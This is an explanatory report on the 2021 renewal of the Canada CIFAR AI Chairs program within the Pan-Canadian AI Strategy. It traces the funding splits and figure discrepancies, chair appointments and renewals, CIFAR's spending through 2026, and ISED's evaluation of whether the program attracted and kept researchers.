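# The Renewal of the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs Program in Budget 2021

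## What did Budget 2021 renew, and how was the $443.8 million divided?

The Canada CIFAR AI Chairs program funds artificial intelligence (AI) researchers at Canadian universities. It is part of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy. The federal government launched the strategy in 2017 and renewed it in April 2021, when its budget proposed up to $443.8 million over ten years. The money for the chairs comes from the $162.2 million of that sum meant for academic talent. Dollar amounts are Canadian, and federal fiscal years run from April 1 to March 31.

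### CIFAR, the institutes and phase one

CIFAR, formerly the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, is a non-profit organization founded in 1982. It brings together researchers from different disciplines and countries for multi-year programs on fundamental questions, and started its first AI program in 1983. Three of its fellows, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, shared the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, in 2019. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department in charge of the AI strategy, has helped fund CIFAR's general work since 1987. CIFAR runs the talent and research side of the strategy for the government under a separate contract. In an evaluation of its funding to CIFAR, ISED (2022) put the general work at about $21 million a year between 2016 and 2021 and the AI strategy at about $16 million.

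Much of the strategy's activity happens at three national institutes for AI. Edmonton has Amii, Montreal has Mila, and Toronto has the Vector Institute. Each institute does research, trains students, helps companies use AI, and works closely with universities in its region.

A chair in this program is an award to a named researcher, not the position of department head. CIFAR (2022) describes it as long-term, dedicated funding that lets university-affiliated faculty run a research program and train students. The award lasts five years, and CIFAR can renew it. Every holder is affiliated with one of the three institutes.

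Phase one of the strategy began with the 2017 federal budget, which gave CIFAR $125 million, planned for 2017 to 2022. CIFAR announced the first 29 chairs in 2018. By June 2022 it had recruited more than 100, half of them from outside Canada, according to *CIFAR announces plans for second phase of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Sandusky, 2022). ISED found that 93% of the phase-one money had gone directly to the institutes, while CIFAR kept 7% for administration, coordination and a program on AI's effects on society. CIFAR was still spending the 2017 money as late as 2024–25, after phase two had begun.

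### The decision of April 2021

The government presented its budget on April 19, 2021, as a plan for recovery from the COVID-19 pandemic. The AI passage in Department of Finance Canada's *A Recovery Plan for Jobs, Growth, and Resilience* (2021) takes up less than a page of a chapter on helping Canadian businesses grow. The budget describes AI as one of the great technological changes of the age and says Canada already has research communities, homegrown talent and a range of young companies. It argues that these innovators need investment if the Canadian economy is to benefit from the growth ahead. It also argues that a strong position in AI would help ensure "Canadian values are embedded across widely used, global platforms."

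This is mostly a case for industrial policy. The closest the budget comes to justifying spending on professors is a stated hope, in the introduction to its research and innovation measures, of building a "global brand" that attracts talent and capital. The AI passage doesn't estimate how many researchers Canada stood to lose or set a target for the number of chairs.

The budget proposes "up to" $443.8 million, which makes the figure a ceiling. The backgrounder that the finance department published the same day, Government of Canada's *Budget 2021* (2021), omits both the words "up to" and the division into parts. Most later accounts treat the figure as a flat commitment.

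AI was one of three research fields that got a national strategy in the budget. Quantum technology got $360 million over seven years, and genomics got $400 million over six. ISED's *Question Period Note* (2021), a briefing that prepared the innovation minister for questions in Parliament that October, included all three in about $3 billion of new research and science funding. It described them as fast-growing fields that are critical to Canadians' safety, attract large investments and create well-paying jobs.

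### The five parts

The budget split the AI money into five parts. It named CIFAR as the recipient of two and left the other recipients to be named later. The table lists those recipients and shows how the government later split the commercialization money in two.

| Amount | Years | Recipient | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$185 million** | 2021–22 to 2025–26 | Two groups of recipients: | Turning AI research into products and getting businesses to use them |
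| – of which $60 million | 2021–22 to 2025–26 | Amii, Mila and the Vector Institute | Helping companies develop and adopt AI |
| – of which $125 million | 2021–22 to 2025–26 | Global Innovation Clusters | Joint AI projects with industry |
| **$162.2 million** | 2021–22 to 2030–31 | CIFAR | Keeping and attracting academic talent |
| **$48 million** | 2021–22 to 2025–26 | CIFAR | CIFAR's wider research, training and knowledge-sharing programs |
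| **$40 million** | 2022–23 to 2026–27 | Digital Research Alliance of Canada | Computing capacity for AI researchers |
| **$8.6 million** | 2021–22 to 2025–26 | Standards Council of Canada | Developing and promoting AI standards |
| **$443.8 million** | | | **Total of the five parts** |

The parts add up exactly: 185 + 162.2 + 48 + 40 + 8.6 = 443.8.

Commercialization got the largest share, about 42%, and academic talent came second with about 37%. This was a change from phase one, which had been a research and talent program. The trade publication BetaKit described phase two as a turn toward commercialization and standards, with talent alongside. The change came partly from the government's own advisers. ISED's *Annual report 2020–21* on its AI advisory council links several of the budget's main AI investments to the findings of the council's working group on commercialization.

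The plan for that money was less clear outside government. Two weeks after the budget, Galang (2021) reported in *As federal budget doubles down on AI funding, industry leaders hope for a greater push to commercialize* that nobody yet knew whether it would solve Canada's old difficulty in turning AI research into business at home. The government eventually chose to use existing organizations. Each institute could receive up to $20 million over five years. The other $125 million went to the Global Innovation Clusters, five federally funded industry groups that the government had earlier called superclusters. One of them, Scale AI, specializes in AI.

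The phrase "over ten years" applies only to the talent money; the other four parts each last five years. The budget's spending table puts $368 million of the total, or 83%, in the years up to 2025–26. That leaves about $76 million for the second half of the decade, nearly all of which must be talent money, since only the last year of the computing funds remains by then. Dividing $443.8 million by ten therefore gives a yearly figure that is far too low for the first half of the period and far too high for the second.

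A long horizon is valuable for a program that makes five-year awards to people deciding where to build a career, but the annual talent funding was not large. Spread evenly, $162.2 million over ten years comes to about $16 million a year, compared with $25 million a year for phase one's $125 million over five years. This comparison slightly understates phase two's funding, because the institutes now had a separate $60 million for their work with companies. Phase one had also spent more slowly than planned, at close to $16 million a year, so on paper the budget extended the talent program at roughly its existing pace.

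The budget also said the talent money should help "across Canada," and named Alberta, British Columbia, Ontario and Quebec. British Columbia has none of the three institutes, but a researcher there can hold a chair by affiliating with an institute in another province. The University of British Columbia was among the universities with new chairs in April 2023.

### $162.2 million, $160 million or $208 million

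Three different figures circulate for CIFAR's share of phase two.

The first, $162.2 million, is the budget's figure for academic talent. The second, $160 million, comes from the formal launch of phase two on June 22, 2022, which the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, announced in Toronto. The Government of Canada (2022) listed this amount for CIFAR to attract, keep and develop academic researchers and to maintain centres of research and training at the institutes. The *Financial Statements of The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research* (2025), audited by KPMG, record the same amount in a ten-year contribution agreement, under which ISED pays CIFAR for stated purposes.

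The $2.2 million difference also affects the total. The six amounts in the launch announcement add up to $441.6 million, although the announcement gives the total as "more than $443 million." One ISED document lists both $160 million, in a timeline, and $162.2 million, in a list of budget items, without comment. None of the budget, the launch announcement, ISED's evaluations or CIFAR's accounts explains the gap. ISED may have kept the money to administer the program, as departments often do, but this is only a guess. At $220,000 a year, the money would pay for a couple of officials.

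Hemmadi (2023), in *CIFAR names 8 new research chairs under renewed Pan-Canadian AI Strategy*, still cited the older figure of $162.2 million ten months after the launch. That figure correctly describes the budget, but CIFAR can spend $160 million on AI talent.

The third figure, $208 million, is more misleading. It is the sum of the $160 million and the $48 million for CIFAR's wider programs. Sandusky, writing for CIFAR on the day of the launch, gave "up to $208 million" as CIFAR's part of the strategy. ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) lists the same amount next to a description that mentions only chairs and the institutes. ISED's current overview of the policy, *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, spreads the whole $208 million over ten years.

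The $48 million has its own agreement, which runs for five years from April 1, 2021, and requires CIFAR to match the federal contribution with money from non-federal sources. Each share was $11.2 million in 2024–25. The money supports a general research institute, whose programs cover subjects such as fungal disease, child development, quantum materials and the future of cities. The program closest to AI, Learning in Machines & Brains, cost $728,000 in 2024–25, out of $13.6 million for all the research programs. Some of the others, such as the one on consciousness, may touch on AI too, but most of the $48 million pays for things that few people would call AI policy. Without the $48 million, the AI strategy's total falls to $395.8 million.

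### What the $160 million pays for

The $160 million funds the chairs as well as research, training and collaboration at the three institutes, along with national programs that CIFAR runs itself. The institutes therefore receive phase-two money directly from ISED for work with companies and through CIFAR for academic work. ISED found that about half of the institutes' revenue comes from provinces, industry partners and fees.

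CIFAR and ISED have published no planned division of the $160 million between chairs and everything else. What CIFAR does publish is how it spent its AI strategy money each year. In millions of dollars:

| Category | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Chairs program | 17.5 | 20.7 |
| Support for the institutes | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| National activities | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR's AI secretariat | 1.2 | 1.3 |
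| AI & Society program | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| **Total** | **27.7** | **30.3** |

Chairs accounted for 63% of the spending in the first of these years and 68% in the second. This is consistent with the finding that 93% of phase-one money flowed to the institutes, because the table groups spending by purpose, while the 93% is based on who received the money. Chair funds that pass through an institute to a researcher can therefore count toward both the chairs' share and the institutes' share.

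Those percentages are not a reliable guide to the whole agreement. Applied to the full $160 million, they would give the chairs between $101 million and $109 million, but the table mixes money from both phases, and the accounts do not show which phase paid for which category. Phase one supplied more than half of the federal AI strategy funding that CIFAR used in 2023–24 and about a fifth in 2024–25. Support for the institutes also barely changed while spending on chairs grew by $3.2 million, so the institutes' support looks more like a fixed annual sum than a percentage. If it stays at $6 million for all ten years and comes entirely from phase-two money, it will total $60 million, leaving at most $100 million for the chairs and CIFAR's other AI programs together.

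## What was the renewed program meant to do, and how does a chair work?

In 2021 the government kept the purpose of the chairs almost unchanged while it widened the strategy around them.

### The goals of the two phases

CIFAR's 2018 strategy page listed four goals for phase one. CIFAR wanted more outstanding AI researchers and skilled graduates in Canada, and connected centres of excellence in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. It also planned to develop expertise on the economic, ethical, policy and legal effects of AI and to support a national research community. It mentioned companies only further down the page, where it included the transfer of discoveries to the private and public sectors among its expected results. Most of the money went to recruitment. Galang (2019), in *CIFAR expands AI research chairs, announces new research programs*, put the budget for chairs at $86.5 million of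 the $125 million, or 69%.

ISED groups the strategy's phase two work into three pillars: commercialization, standards, and talent and research. The third includes CIFAR's work and computing capacity for researchers. ISED describes this pillar as a renewal of phase one's research and talent activities, so the government added goals without dropping any. Champagne, the innovation minister, called phase one "mission accomplished" when he launched phase two, according to BetaKit's *CIFAR appoints 8 new AI chairs*.

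Some technology executives questioned whether recruiting professors was the right mission, Hemmadi reported in 2023, because they worried that foreign companies would hire the researchers and get most of the benefit. People involved in the strategy replied that it was training enough talent for everyone. The commercialization pillar partly addresses the executives' concern, but it doesn't stop chairs or their students from working for foreign companies.

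The stated ambition also changed slightly. In 2018 CIFAR expected to "enhance" Canada's international profile in AI research, whereas for phase two ISED wants Canada's profile, capacity and competitiveness in research to be "maintained." The new verb may be an accident of drafting, but it fits a program that was about to spend much of its money on people it had already recruited.

Sandusky set out CIFAR's own plan on the day of the June 2022 launch. CIFAR would keep recruiting and retaining chairs, though the plan set no number of them, and would concentrate on two fields it considered promising, AI for health and AI for energy and the environment. The plan also includes new commercialization and computing programs, which CIFAR would run with partners, and research on AI's effects on society, including ways to support groups that are underrepresented in the field.

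By October 2022 CIFAR had four priority areas: basic AI research, responsible use of the technology, health, and energy and the environment. These areas exclude very little, since almost any machine-learning theorist does basic AI research. Geoffrey Rockwell, a professor of philosophy and digital humanities who studies video games as well as AI ethics, got a chair in 2024. Abigail Azari, who uses machine learning to study planets and space physics, got one in 2025, though her work doesn't fit comfortably into any of the four areas.

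The numerical targets came from the government. ISED's evaluation gives two for the chairs program, both for March 31, 2026: 135 chairs and 160 graduates supervised by chairs. It compares the graduate target with single-year counts, so 160 is presumably a yearly figure.

Neither target measures whether anyone moved to Canada or stayed there. In phase one, CIFAR (2018) planned about 50 chairs and promised to recruit at least half from abroad. ISED lists no such condition for phase two. The institutes could therefore reach 135 by nominating professors who already worked at Canadian universities, which might still help keep them in the country.

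### From a university job to a chair

A researcher needs a university post before getting a chair, and CIFAR doesn't provide the post. According to Amii's account of its recruitment campaign with the University of Alberta, the university usually puts the successful candidate on the tenure track first, and the candidate then becomes eligible for nomination. The campaign brought in 25 researchers with $30 million from Amii, but only some of them have become chairs, according to the University of Alberta's *U of A, Amii announce successful $30M recruitment campaign* (2026).

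The fullest published account of the next steps dates from 2018, and CIFAR may have changed details since. Only the three institutes can nominate researchers. A nominee must be a leader in the field or, if early in their career, have shown the potential to become one, and their research must match the institute's priorities. A university that wants a chair for one of its professors can't apply directly. Under the 2018 rules, its vice-president of research had to contact CIFAR, which then put the university in touch with the right institute.

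This arrangement gives the institutes a good deal of control over which fields grow, and their choices probably have more influence than CIFAR's broad priority areas. Amii is the clearest example. Its chief executive, Cam Linke, has said he wants people with "a foot in two different domains" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors*). Amii's three new chairs of April 2025 work on robotics, planetary science and the use of AI in hospitals.

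An international scientific committee reviews the nominations and recommends appointments to CIFAR's board of directors. Shirley Tilghman, a former president of Princeton University, chaired the first committee. Its members came from universities and public research bodies, and from Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and Facebook. They knew the field and had no Canadian university posts to protect, but several worked for companies that compete with universities for the same researchers. ISED interviewed some committee members for its evaluation, which indicates that the committee continued into phase two.

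The successful nominee then belongs to both a university and an institute, which can be far apart. Yuhong Guo works at Carleton University in Ottawa and holds a chair through Amii in Edmonton. Professors at the same university can belong to different institutes. Three University of British Columbia researchers became chairs in February 2024; one joined Amii and two joined the Vector Institute.

An appointment keeps a researcher attached to a Canadian university, but a chair can also be affiliated with a company. On its current program page, CIFAR lists Sanja Fidler under both the University of Toronto and the chipmaker NVIDIA, and Joelle Pineau under both McGill University and the AI company Cohere.

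### What the money pays for

In phase one, the award covered direct research costs, such as equipment and graduate students' salaries, and a personal stipend for the holder, according to Research Money's *CIFAR unveils first cohort of AI chairs*. Chairs also use the money to hire postdoctoral researchers.

In *Strengthening Canada's AI talent ecosystem*, Brooks (2025) asked several chairs what the funding had changed. Csaba Szepesvári of the University of Alberta had hired more postdoctoral researchers, and his students depended less on paid teaching and had more time for research. His colleague Rupam Mahmood pointed to a paper in *Nature* that took four years, longer than many grants last. CIFAR published these interviews and had just renewed both men's awards, so praise was to be expected. The details still show that the award mostly pays for people's time. ISED's interviewees gave a similar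 account and valued the freedom to change direction quickly, for example toward AI safety.

CIFAR gives no award size on its program page. In 2018 it announced $30 million for the first 29 chairs, an average of about $1.03 million each, or $207,000 a year. The average appears to have fallen since. CIFAR's impact report for 2024–25 counted 126 chairs, and it spent $20.7 million on the program that year, which averages about $164,000 per chair. The last awards from the 2021 funding, made in May 2026, totaled $24 million for 42 people. If that sum covers their full terms, the average is about $114,000 a year each.

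These averages are rough, because CIFAR may pay a senior professor more than a new one, or a new chair more than a renewed one, and the 2024–25 figure may include costs other than awards. But even the highest of the three estimates is too low to cover both a professor's salary and a large laboratory, so a chair will usually need other grants as well.

### How renewal works

A renewal adds another five years to a chair's term. CIFAR announced the first renewals of phase two in April 2023. Sandusky (2023) wrote in *Canada's AI leadership strengthened through new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* that they followed "a rigorous panel review" of the chairs' "accomplishments and leadership."

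CIFAR has published little about the renewal test beyond that phrase. "Accomplishments" presumably means research and training, and "leadership" could mean work for the institute or the wider field. CIFAR doesn't publish how it weighs the two or how many applicants it turns down, so it is hard to tell whether renewal is competitive or whether nearly every active chair can expect it.

### The appointments from 2022 to April 2025

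CIFAR named the first eight chairs of phase two on October 27, 2022, four months after the launch. In April 2023 it added eight more, bringing the total to 126, and renewed seven chairs from 2017–18. In February 2024 it named five new chairs and renewed three (Sandusky, 2024, *CIFAR welcomes five new Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*). In April 2025 it named three new chairs and renewed seven.

| Announcement | New chairs | Renewed chairs |
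|---|---|---|
| October 27, 2022 | 8 (7 Vector, 1 Amii) | 0 |
| April 27, 2023 | 8 (3 Mila, 3 Vector, 2 Amii) | 7 (all Vector) |
| February 13, 2024 | 5 (2 Amii, 2 Vector, 1 Mila) | 3 (2 Mila, 1 Amii) |
| April 16, 2025 | 3 (all Amii) | 7 (5 Amii, 2 Mila) |
| **Total** | **24** | **17** |

Some of the 24 new chairs were new only to the program. Linglong Kong, for instance, already held a Canada Research Chair, from a separate federal program, at the University of Alberta. The October 2022 group kept their university posts and added an affiliation with an institute, though BetaKit's description of them as "joining" the institutes "from" their universities could suggest they changed jobs.

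The new chairs were spread more widely than the institutes' locations would suggest. The University of Alberta had seven of the 24, and the University of British Columbia had six, although British Columbia has no institute. The University of Toronto, in the same city as the Vector Institute, had only two, but it already had many chairs from phase one, including some that CIFAR renewed in 2023.

New appointments didn't always increase the total number of chairs. CIFAR had 126 chairs in April 2023, appointed five more in February 2024, and still reported 126 for 2024–25. If it counted the same way each time, at least five people left the program in between, because they moved, gave up the award or weren't renewed when their term ended.

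### Why renewals compete with new appointments

CIFAR pays for new and renewed chairs out of the same fixed sum, so each five-year renewal uses money that could have gone to someone new. Suppose a five-year award costs $1 million, close to the 2018 average, and CIFAR has $100 million for chairs over the ten years. It could support 100 people for five years each, 50 people for ten years each, or a mixture of the two.

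CIFAR entered phase two with more than 100 chairs whose first terms would all end by 2027. Renewing every one at $1 million would have used the whole $100 million, leaving nothing for new chairs. At the 2024–25 rate of $20.7 million a year, $100 million would last less than five years.

The government asked CIFAR to attract researchers and to keep them. CIFAR managed to do some of both. It still had phase-one money to spend until 2024–25, some chairs departed, and the average award seems to have shrunk. But CIFAR still had to choose how to divide the money between the two goals, and the government published no rule for doing so.

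There are good reasons to favour renewals. A professor who loses the award may have doctoral students halfway through their degrees, and a researcher with offers from abroad may leave if they lose it. But a program that mostly renews chairs has less to offer young researchers and can't move quickly into new fields. The balance shifted toward renewal as the phase-one terms ran out. New chairs outnumbered renewed ones in each of the first three rounds, but in April 2025 there were more than twice as many renewals as new appointments, and CIFAR's *Advancing AI research in Canada* (2025) presented two new chairs and ten renewed ones that October.

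CIFAR also had only about half of the ten years in which to make full-length awards. Its agreement ends in March 2031, so any five-year award that starts after the spring of 2026 runs past the end of the funding.

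## When was the money spent, was any of it moved, and what happened when it ran out?

CIFAR was slow to spend the phase-two money because it still had phase-one money left. By March 31, 2025, four years into the ten-year agreement, it had used $45.2 million of the $160 million, or 28%. Less than 14 months later, it had promised the rest.

### Two agreements at once

CIFAR now describes the phase-one contract as a nine-year agreement, which would end in 2026 instead of 2022. CIFAR used the last of the $125 million in the year to March 2025.

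CIFAR's audited accounts show how much of each agreement it recognized as revenue. Under its accounting method, money given for a set purpose generally counts as revenue in the year when CIFAR incurs the related costs. Recognized revenue is therefore a close guide to spending. In millions of dollars:

| Period | Phase one | Phase two | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to March 2023 | 103.5 | 10.4 | 113.9 |
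| 2023–24 | 15.8 | 10.9 | 26.6 |
| 2024–25 | 5.7 | 23.9 | 29.7 |
| Left on March 31, 2025 | 0 | 114.8 | 114.8 |
| **Total** | **125** | **160** | **285** |

The first row comes from subtracting the later years from the totals, and some rows are off by $0.1 million because of rounding.

In March 2023, a year after phase one was due to end, CIFAR still had $21.5 million of phase-one money left. If it had spent the phase-two money evenly over ten years, it would have used $64 million by March 2025, $18.8 million more than it actually did. The leftover phase-one money is enough to explain that whole difference. Slow recruitment in the early years may be part of the reason phase one ran so late.

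The overlap also made the program look more affordable than it was. CIFAR drew $29.7 million from the two agreements in 2024–25, and phase two has covered the full cost since then. The remaining $114.8 million is about $19 million a year over six years, roughly a third less than CIFAR was drawing. At the 2024–25 rate, it would run out in early 2029, two years before the agreement ends. CIFAR was therefore already on course to either shrink the program or ask for more money.

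### Money moved to later years

In its evaluation of phase two, ISED found that CIFAR's funding timelines had changed several times and that CIFAR had deferred unspent money from one year to the next. Deferred money keeps its original purpose, whereas a reallocation would give it to another recipient or use it for something else.

ISED doesn't give the size or dates of the deferrals. The accounts show that CIFAR began 2024–25 with $842,000 of AI strategy money that it had received but not yet used, and ended the year with none, so it wasn't building up unspent federal cash. The $114.8 million was money the government had agreed to pay in later years.

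Other parts of phase two also ran late. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which handles the computing money, had planned to spend about $619,000 in 2022–23 but spent nothing. The next year it spent a little over half of what it had planned. The three institutes spent their commercialization money on schedule.

There is no sign that money was moved out of the talent envelope. As of March 2025, the amount CIFAR had used and the amount it had yet to receive added up to the full $160 million, and ISED mentions no transfer in its findings on spending.

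Departments record amendments in the federal register of grants and contributions, so it should show any change in the agreement's value. The official entries for CIFAR's two AI agreements are hard to find, but ProposalForge, a private website, has copied some of the data. Its page *Canadian Institute for Advanced Research* lists three entries for phase two, worth between $160.0 million and $160.2 million, and seven for phase one, all worth $125 million. The repeated entries look like successive versions of the same two agreements, which would be consistent with amendments that changed only the timing.

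This copy is weak evidence, though. It gives no dates and leaves out an AI safety agreement that CIFAR signed in 2024. Its $1.5 billion total for CIFAR comes from counting every version of a grant as a separate grant.

CIFAR could also have moved money between the chairs and its other AI programs without changing the $160 million. Without a published plan to compare with, outsiders would find such a shift hard to detect. CIFAR staff and others told ISED that phase two hadn't fully funded international work on responsible AI, so CIFAR and the participating institutions were paying for some of it from their own budgets.

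### Later money for other purposes

The government added money to the strategy in 2024, but not to the talent envelope. ISED lists $174 million from that year's Fall Economic Statement, the government's mid-year budget update. The institutes' work with companies received $24 million of this over three years. ISED doesn't itemize the other $150 million in its overview, but it still attributes all of CIFAR's funding under the strategy to Budget 2021.

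The addition is clearer in the institutes' contracts. The Government of Canada's register lists Amii's commercialization agreement at $28 million, up from the original maximum of $20 million. ISED amended the agreement in March 2025 to add the new money and extend it by a year, to March 2027. The government lists the same value and end date for the Vector Institute, and the register shows that Mila's agreement was also extended to 2027.

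CIFAR received new AI funding in 2024 for safety research. The Government of Canada records a $27 million agreement, running from November 2024 to March 2029, under a separate program, the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute. CIFAR used $1.6 million of it in the first year and accounts for it separately from the AI strategy. A chair who works on AI safety might benefit from this money, but it doesn't pay for more chairs.

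### The request of July 2025

In July 2025 CIFAR and the three institutes asked Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, for $434 million. The request became public through an access to information request, and Hemmadi (2026), in *AI institutes pushed Ottawa for a $434M renewal of AI strategy*, gave its four parts:

| Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|
| $186 million | Extending the chairs program to 2036 |
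| $108 million | Helping companies develop and adopt AI |
| $75 million | A venture fund for companies founded by scientists |
| $65 million | Administration and operations |

The four bodies suggested taking the $75 million from an existing federal venture capital program, so they needed closer to $359 million in new money. The $186 million would pay for about 180 five-year awards at the 2018 average of $1.03 million, or many more at the lower averages of recent years.

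The proposal was urgent in tone. *Experts warn Canada risks losing top researchers*, a Canadian Press story reposted by FIPA, reports a warning that funding for a key program was running out. According to Hemmadi, the institutes claimed that after March 2026 Canada would "effectively have no instrument in place for additional AI talent recruitment." They pointed out that academics often start looking for a new job up to a year ahead.

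These organizations were asking for money, and their claim was a little too strong, because CIFAR announced 22 new chairs in May 2026. But the date makes sense, because a five-year award starting after spring 2026 would outlast CIFAR's agreement. From then on, CIFAR would have needed a longer agreement or shorter awards, even if some of the money was still uncommitted.

The government left the proposal out of its November 2025 budget. According to ISED, that budget offered $1 billion over 13 years to recruit international researchers through the federal granting councils, the agencies that fund most university research. A university could use that money to hire an AI professor, but the funding didn't extend CIFAR's program.

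Solomon's office said it would consider the chairs as part of a new national AI strategy, which it expected in the first quarter of 2026. The strategy came out in June. Elissa Strome, who runs the AI strategy at CIFAR, told Hemmadi in May that the government's work on the update had been enough to keep the program going for the time being. She said that without nine months of talk about AI in government, "we would be in trouble."

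### The last $24 million

Solomon and CIFAR announced the last awards from the 2021 funding on May 21, 2026, at Upper Bound, an AI conference in Alberta. The awards, worth $24 million, support 42 chairs at nine universities and brought the total number of chairs to 143.

Davidson (2026), in *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent*, lists everyone by name:

| Institute | New | Renewed | Total |
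|---|---|---|---|
| Amii | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| Mila | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Vector Institute | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | **22** | **20** | **42** |

BetaKit's *Canada injects millions into AI research program amid “global war” for talent* reports 20 new chairs and 22 renewals, but the names on CIFAR's list suggest 22 new chairs and 20 renewals.

Amii received 32 of the 42 awards and all but two of the new ones, and 15 of the 22 new chairs work at the University of Alberta. Amii and the university's joint recruitment campaign probably explains much of Amii's large share, because it gave Amii a group of recently hired professors to nominate. Some came from abroad, including Jocelyn Chen and Erin Grant from New York University and the biologist Russell Dinnage from Florida International University.

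Some of the best-known people in the program had their chairs renewed, including Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and error. Hugo Larochelle, Mila's scientific director, also kept his chair.

The awards average about $571,000 each, or $114,000 a year over five years. Renewals had outnumbered new appointments in both 2025 rounds, but this round was split almost evenly between the two. The low average award may have helped CIFAR appoint so many new chairs.

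### Why the money could run out before CIFAR spent it

Hemmadi reported that the program had "allocated all its funding," although CIFAR had probably spent less than half of the $160 million by then. CIFAR commits money when it makes an award and pays it out over the following years. For example, if it awards a professor $600,000 over five years, it has paid $120,000 after one year but can't promise the other $480,000 to anyone else.

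CIFAR hasn't published a schedule of its commitments, but a rough estimate shows how tight the budget had become. The estimate assumes that CIFAR used as much federal money in 2025–26 as the year before, and that its smaller AI programs and its support for the institutes continue at their 2024–25 level until 2031.

| Step | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Phase-two money left in March 2025 | 114.8 |
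| Use in 2025–26 | −29.7 |
| **Left in March 2026** | **85.1** |
| The 42 awards of May 2026 | −24.0 |
| Support for the institutes, five years | −30.0 |
| CIFAR's smaller AI programs, five years | −18.0 |
| **Left for the other 101 chairs** | **13.1** |

On these assumptions, more than half of the $160 million was still unspent in March 2026, yet only about $130,000, or roughly one year of funding, remained for each of the other 101 chairs. The estimate can't be exactly right, because some of those chairs won awards in 2025 that should last until 2030. CIFAR must have spent less in 2025–26 than estimated, planned cuts elsewhere, or counted on other income. Still, it's easy to see why there was no money for another round.

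Strome said that all current chairs had funding until at least March 2027. Many of those with the earliest end dates probably hold awards from phase one. CIFAR announced 48 new appointments and 47 renewals from October 2022 to May 2026, so at least 48 of the 143 current chairs received none of these awards. The first terms of the phase-one chairs were due to end by 2027, and CIFAR had already promised the money that could have paid for their renewals.

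"There's no gap," Strome said, because CIFAR could still renew these chairs if the government extended the program before the fiscal year ended in March 2027. That is a reasonable claim about the funding, but it depends on that extension and doesn't help a professor who has to decide before then whether to accept a doctoral student or a job abroad.

### "AI for All" and the next chairs

The government released its new national strategy, "AI for All," on June 4, 2026, two weeks after the last awards. In it, the government promises to expand the program to nearly 200 chairs, which it describes as an increase of about 70.

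Adding the promised 70 chairs gives "nearly 200" only if the count starts at about 130, roughly the size of the program before the May awards. CIFAR reported 143 chairs in May, and 70 more would make 213, so the promised 70 seem to include some of the people CIFAR had just appointed with the 2021 money.

The organizations that had asked for the money welcomed the plan. Cam Linke, Amii's chief executive, said in University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization* that the expansion gave universities "much needed support." CIFAR's president, Stephen Toope, called the announcement "a powerful affirmation" of the importance of research and talent.

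It is less clear how much the government will pay, and over which years. ISED's overview of the Pan-Canadian strategy already links to "AI for All," but it lists no new money for CIFAR and no new agreement. A program of 200 chairs would cost $33 million a year at the 2024–25 average of about $164,000 per chair, or $23 million a year at the May 2026 average. Both are more than the $19 million a year that CIFAR had left in March 2025 for the chairs, the institutes and everything else in its AI program.

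The government also has less time than it took in 2021, when 14 months passed between the budget and the formal launch of phase two. CIFAR could use phase-one money during that wait, but that money has now run out. The first chairs could lose their funding less than ten months after the new strategy's release.

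## Did the renewed program attract and keep researchers?

The evaluators at ISED concluded that the chairs program was "attracting top global talent" and "retaining researchers." The number of chairs grew, and most survey respondents had thought about working abroad, but it is much harder to tell whether they stayed because of the award.

### How ISED evaluated phase two

The evaluation covers November 2020 to March 2025 and every part of phase two except standards. To judge the talent program, the evaluators used program data, interviews and a survey, which 72 of 120 chairs answered. They held 38 interviews about the strategy as a whole: 15 with chairs and members of the international scientific committee, 14 with leaders of the funded organizations, six with ISED managers, and three with members of a CIFAR program committee. Nearly all the interviewees had a stake in the strategy. ISED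 lists no interviews with researchers who had turned down a chair or left Canada.

The evaluation is dated January 2025, but this is almost certainly a mistake because it contains figures for all of fiscal year 2024–25, which ended in March 2025. ISED (2025) still listed the evaluation as unfinished in a June 2025 planning document, and ISED files it under 2025–26 in its index of evaluations. The correct date is probably January 2026.

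### Chairs and graduates against the targets

Phase one had grown quickly. In its 2022 evaluation of CIFAR, ISED counted 105 chairs in March 2021, against a target of 85. It also divided them into researchers whom the program had recruited and those it had retained. The phase-two evaluation gives only totals:

| Fiscal year | Chairs | Recruited | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 43 | 20 | 23 |
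| 2019–20 | 80 | 44 | 36 |
| 2020–21 | 105 | 55 | 50 |
| 2021–22 | 113 | – | – |
| 2022–23 | 121 | – | – |
| 2023–24 | 129 | – | – |

The program had 129 chairs two years before its deadline of March 31, 2026, close to its target of 135. The number then seems to have fallen. CIFAR had 143 chairs after the May 2026 awards, 22 of them new, so it probably had about 121 just before. Unless the new awards were backdated, the program was about 14 chairs short of its target at the deadline and passed the target seven weeks later.

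The missing split between recruits and retained researchers was the nearest thing to a direct measure of attraction. ISED's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research (SRSR)* (2025), a December briefing for the AI minister, gives the only later figure, a vague "over 50" leading international researchers recruited since 2017. The program already had 55 recruits in March 2021. ISED may have reused an old number, but if the figure was current, phase two had added few people from abroad in its first four and a half years.

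The chairs supervised 254 graduates in 2022–23 and 310 in 2023–24, a little over two per chair each year, against a target of 160. The target was probably too low to be much of a test, since the program exceeded it by 59% in the first year reported. ISED doesn't report how many of these graduates stayed in Canada.

### What the survey can and can't show

Three survey results make up much of the case for the program. Of the chairs who responded, 61% had considered a research post abroad, 42% said their research would not have happened without CIFAR's money, and 84% called the strategy extremely important.

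The figure most relevant to retention is the 61% of researchers who had considered posts abroad as alternatives to the chair. This includes 40% who had considered only foreign posts and 21% who had also looked within Canada. Another 10% had considered other posts only in Canada, and 19% had considered nothing but the chair. The program was therefore supporting many people with some interest in leaving, as a retention program should.

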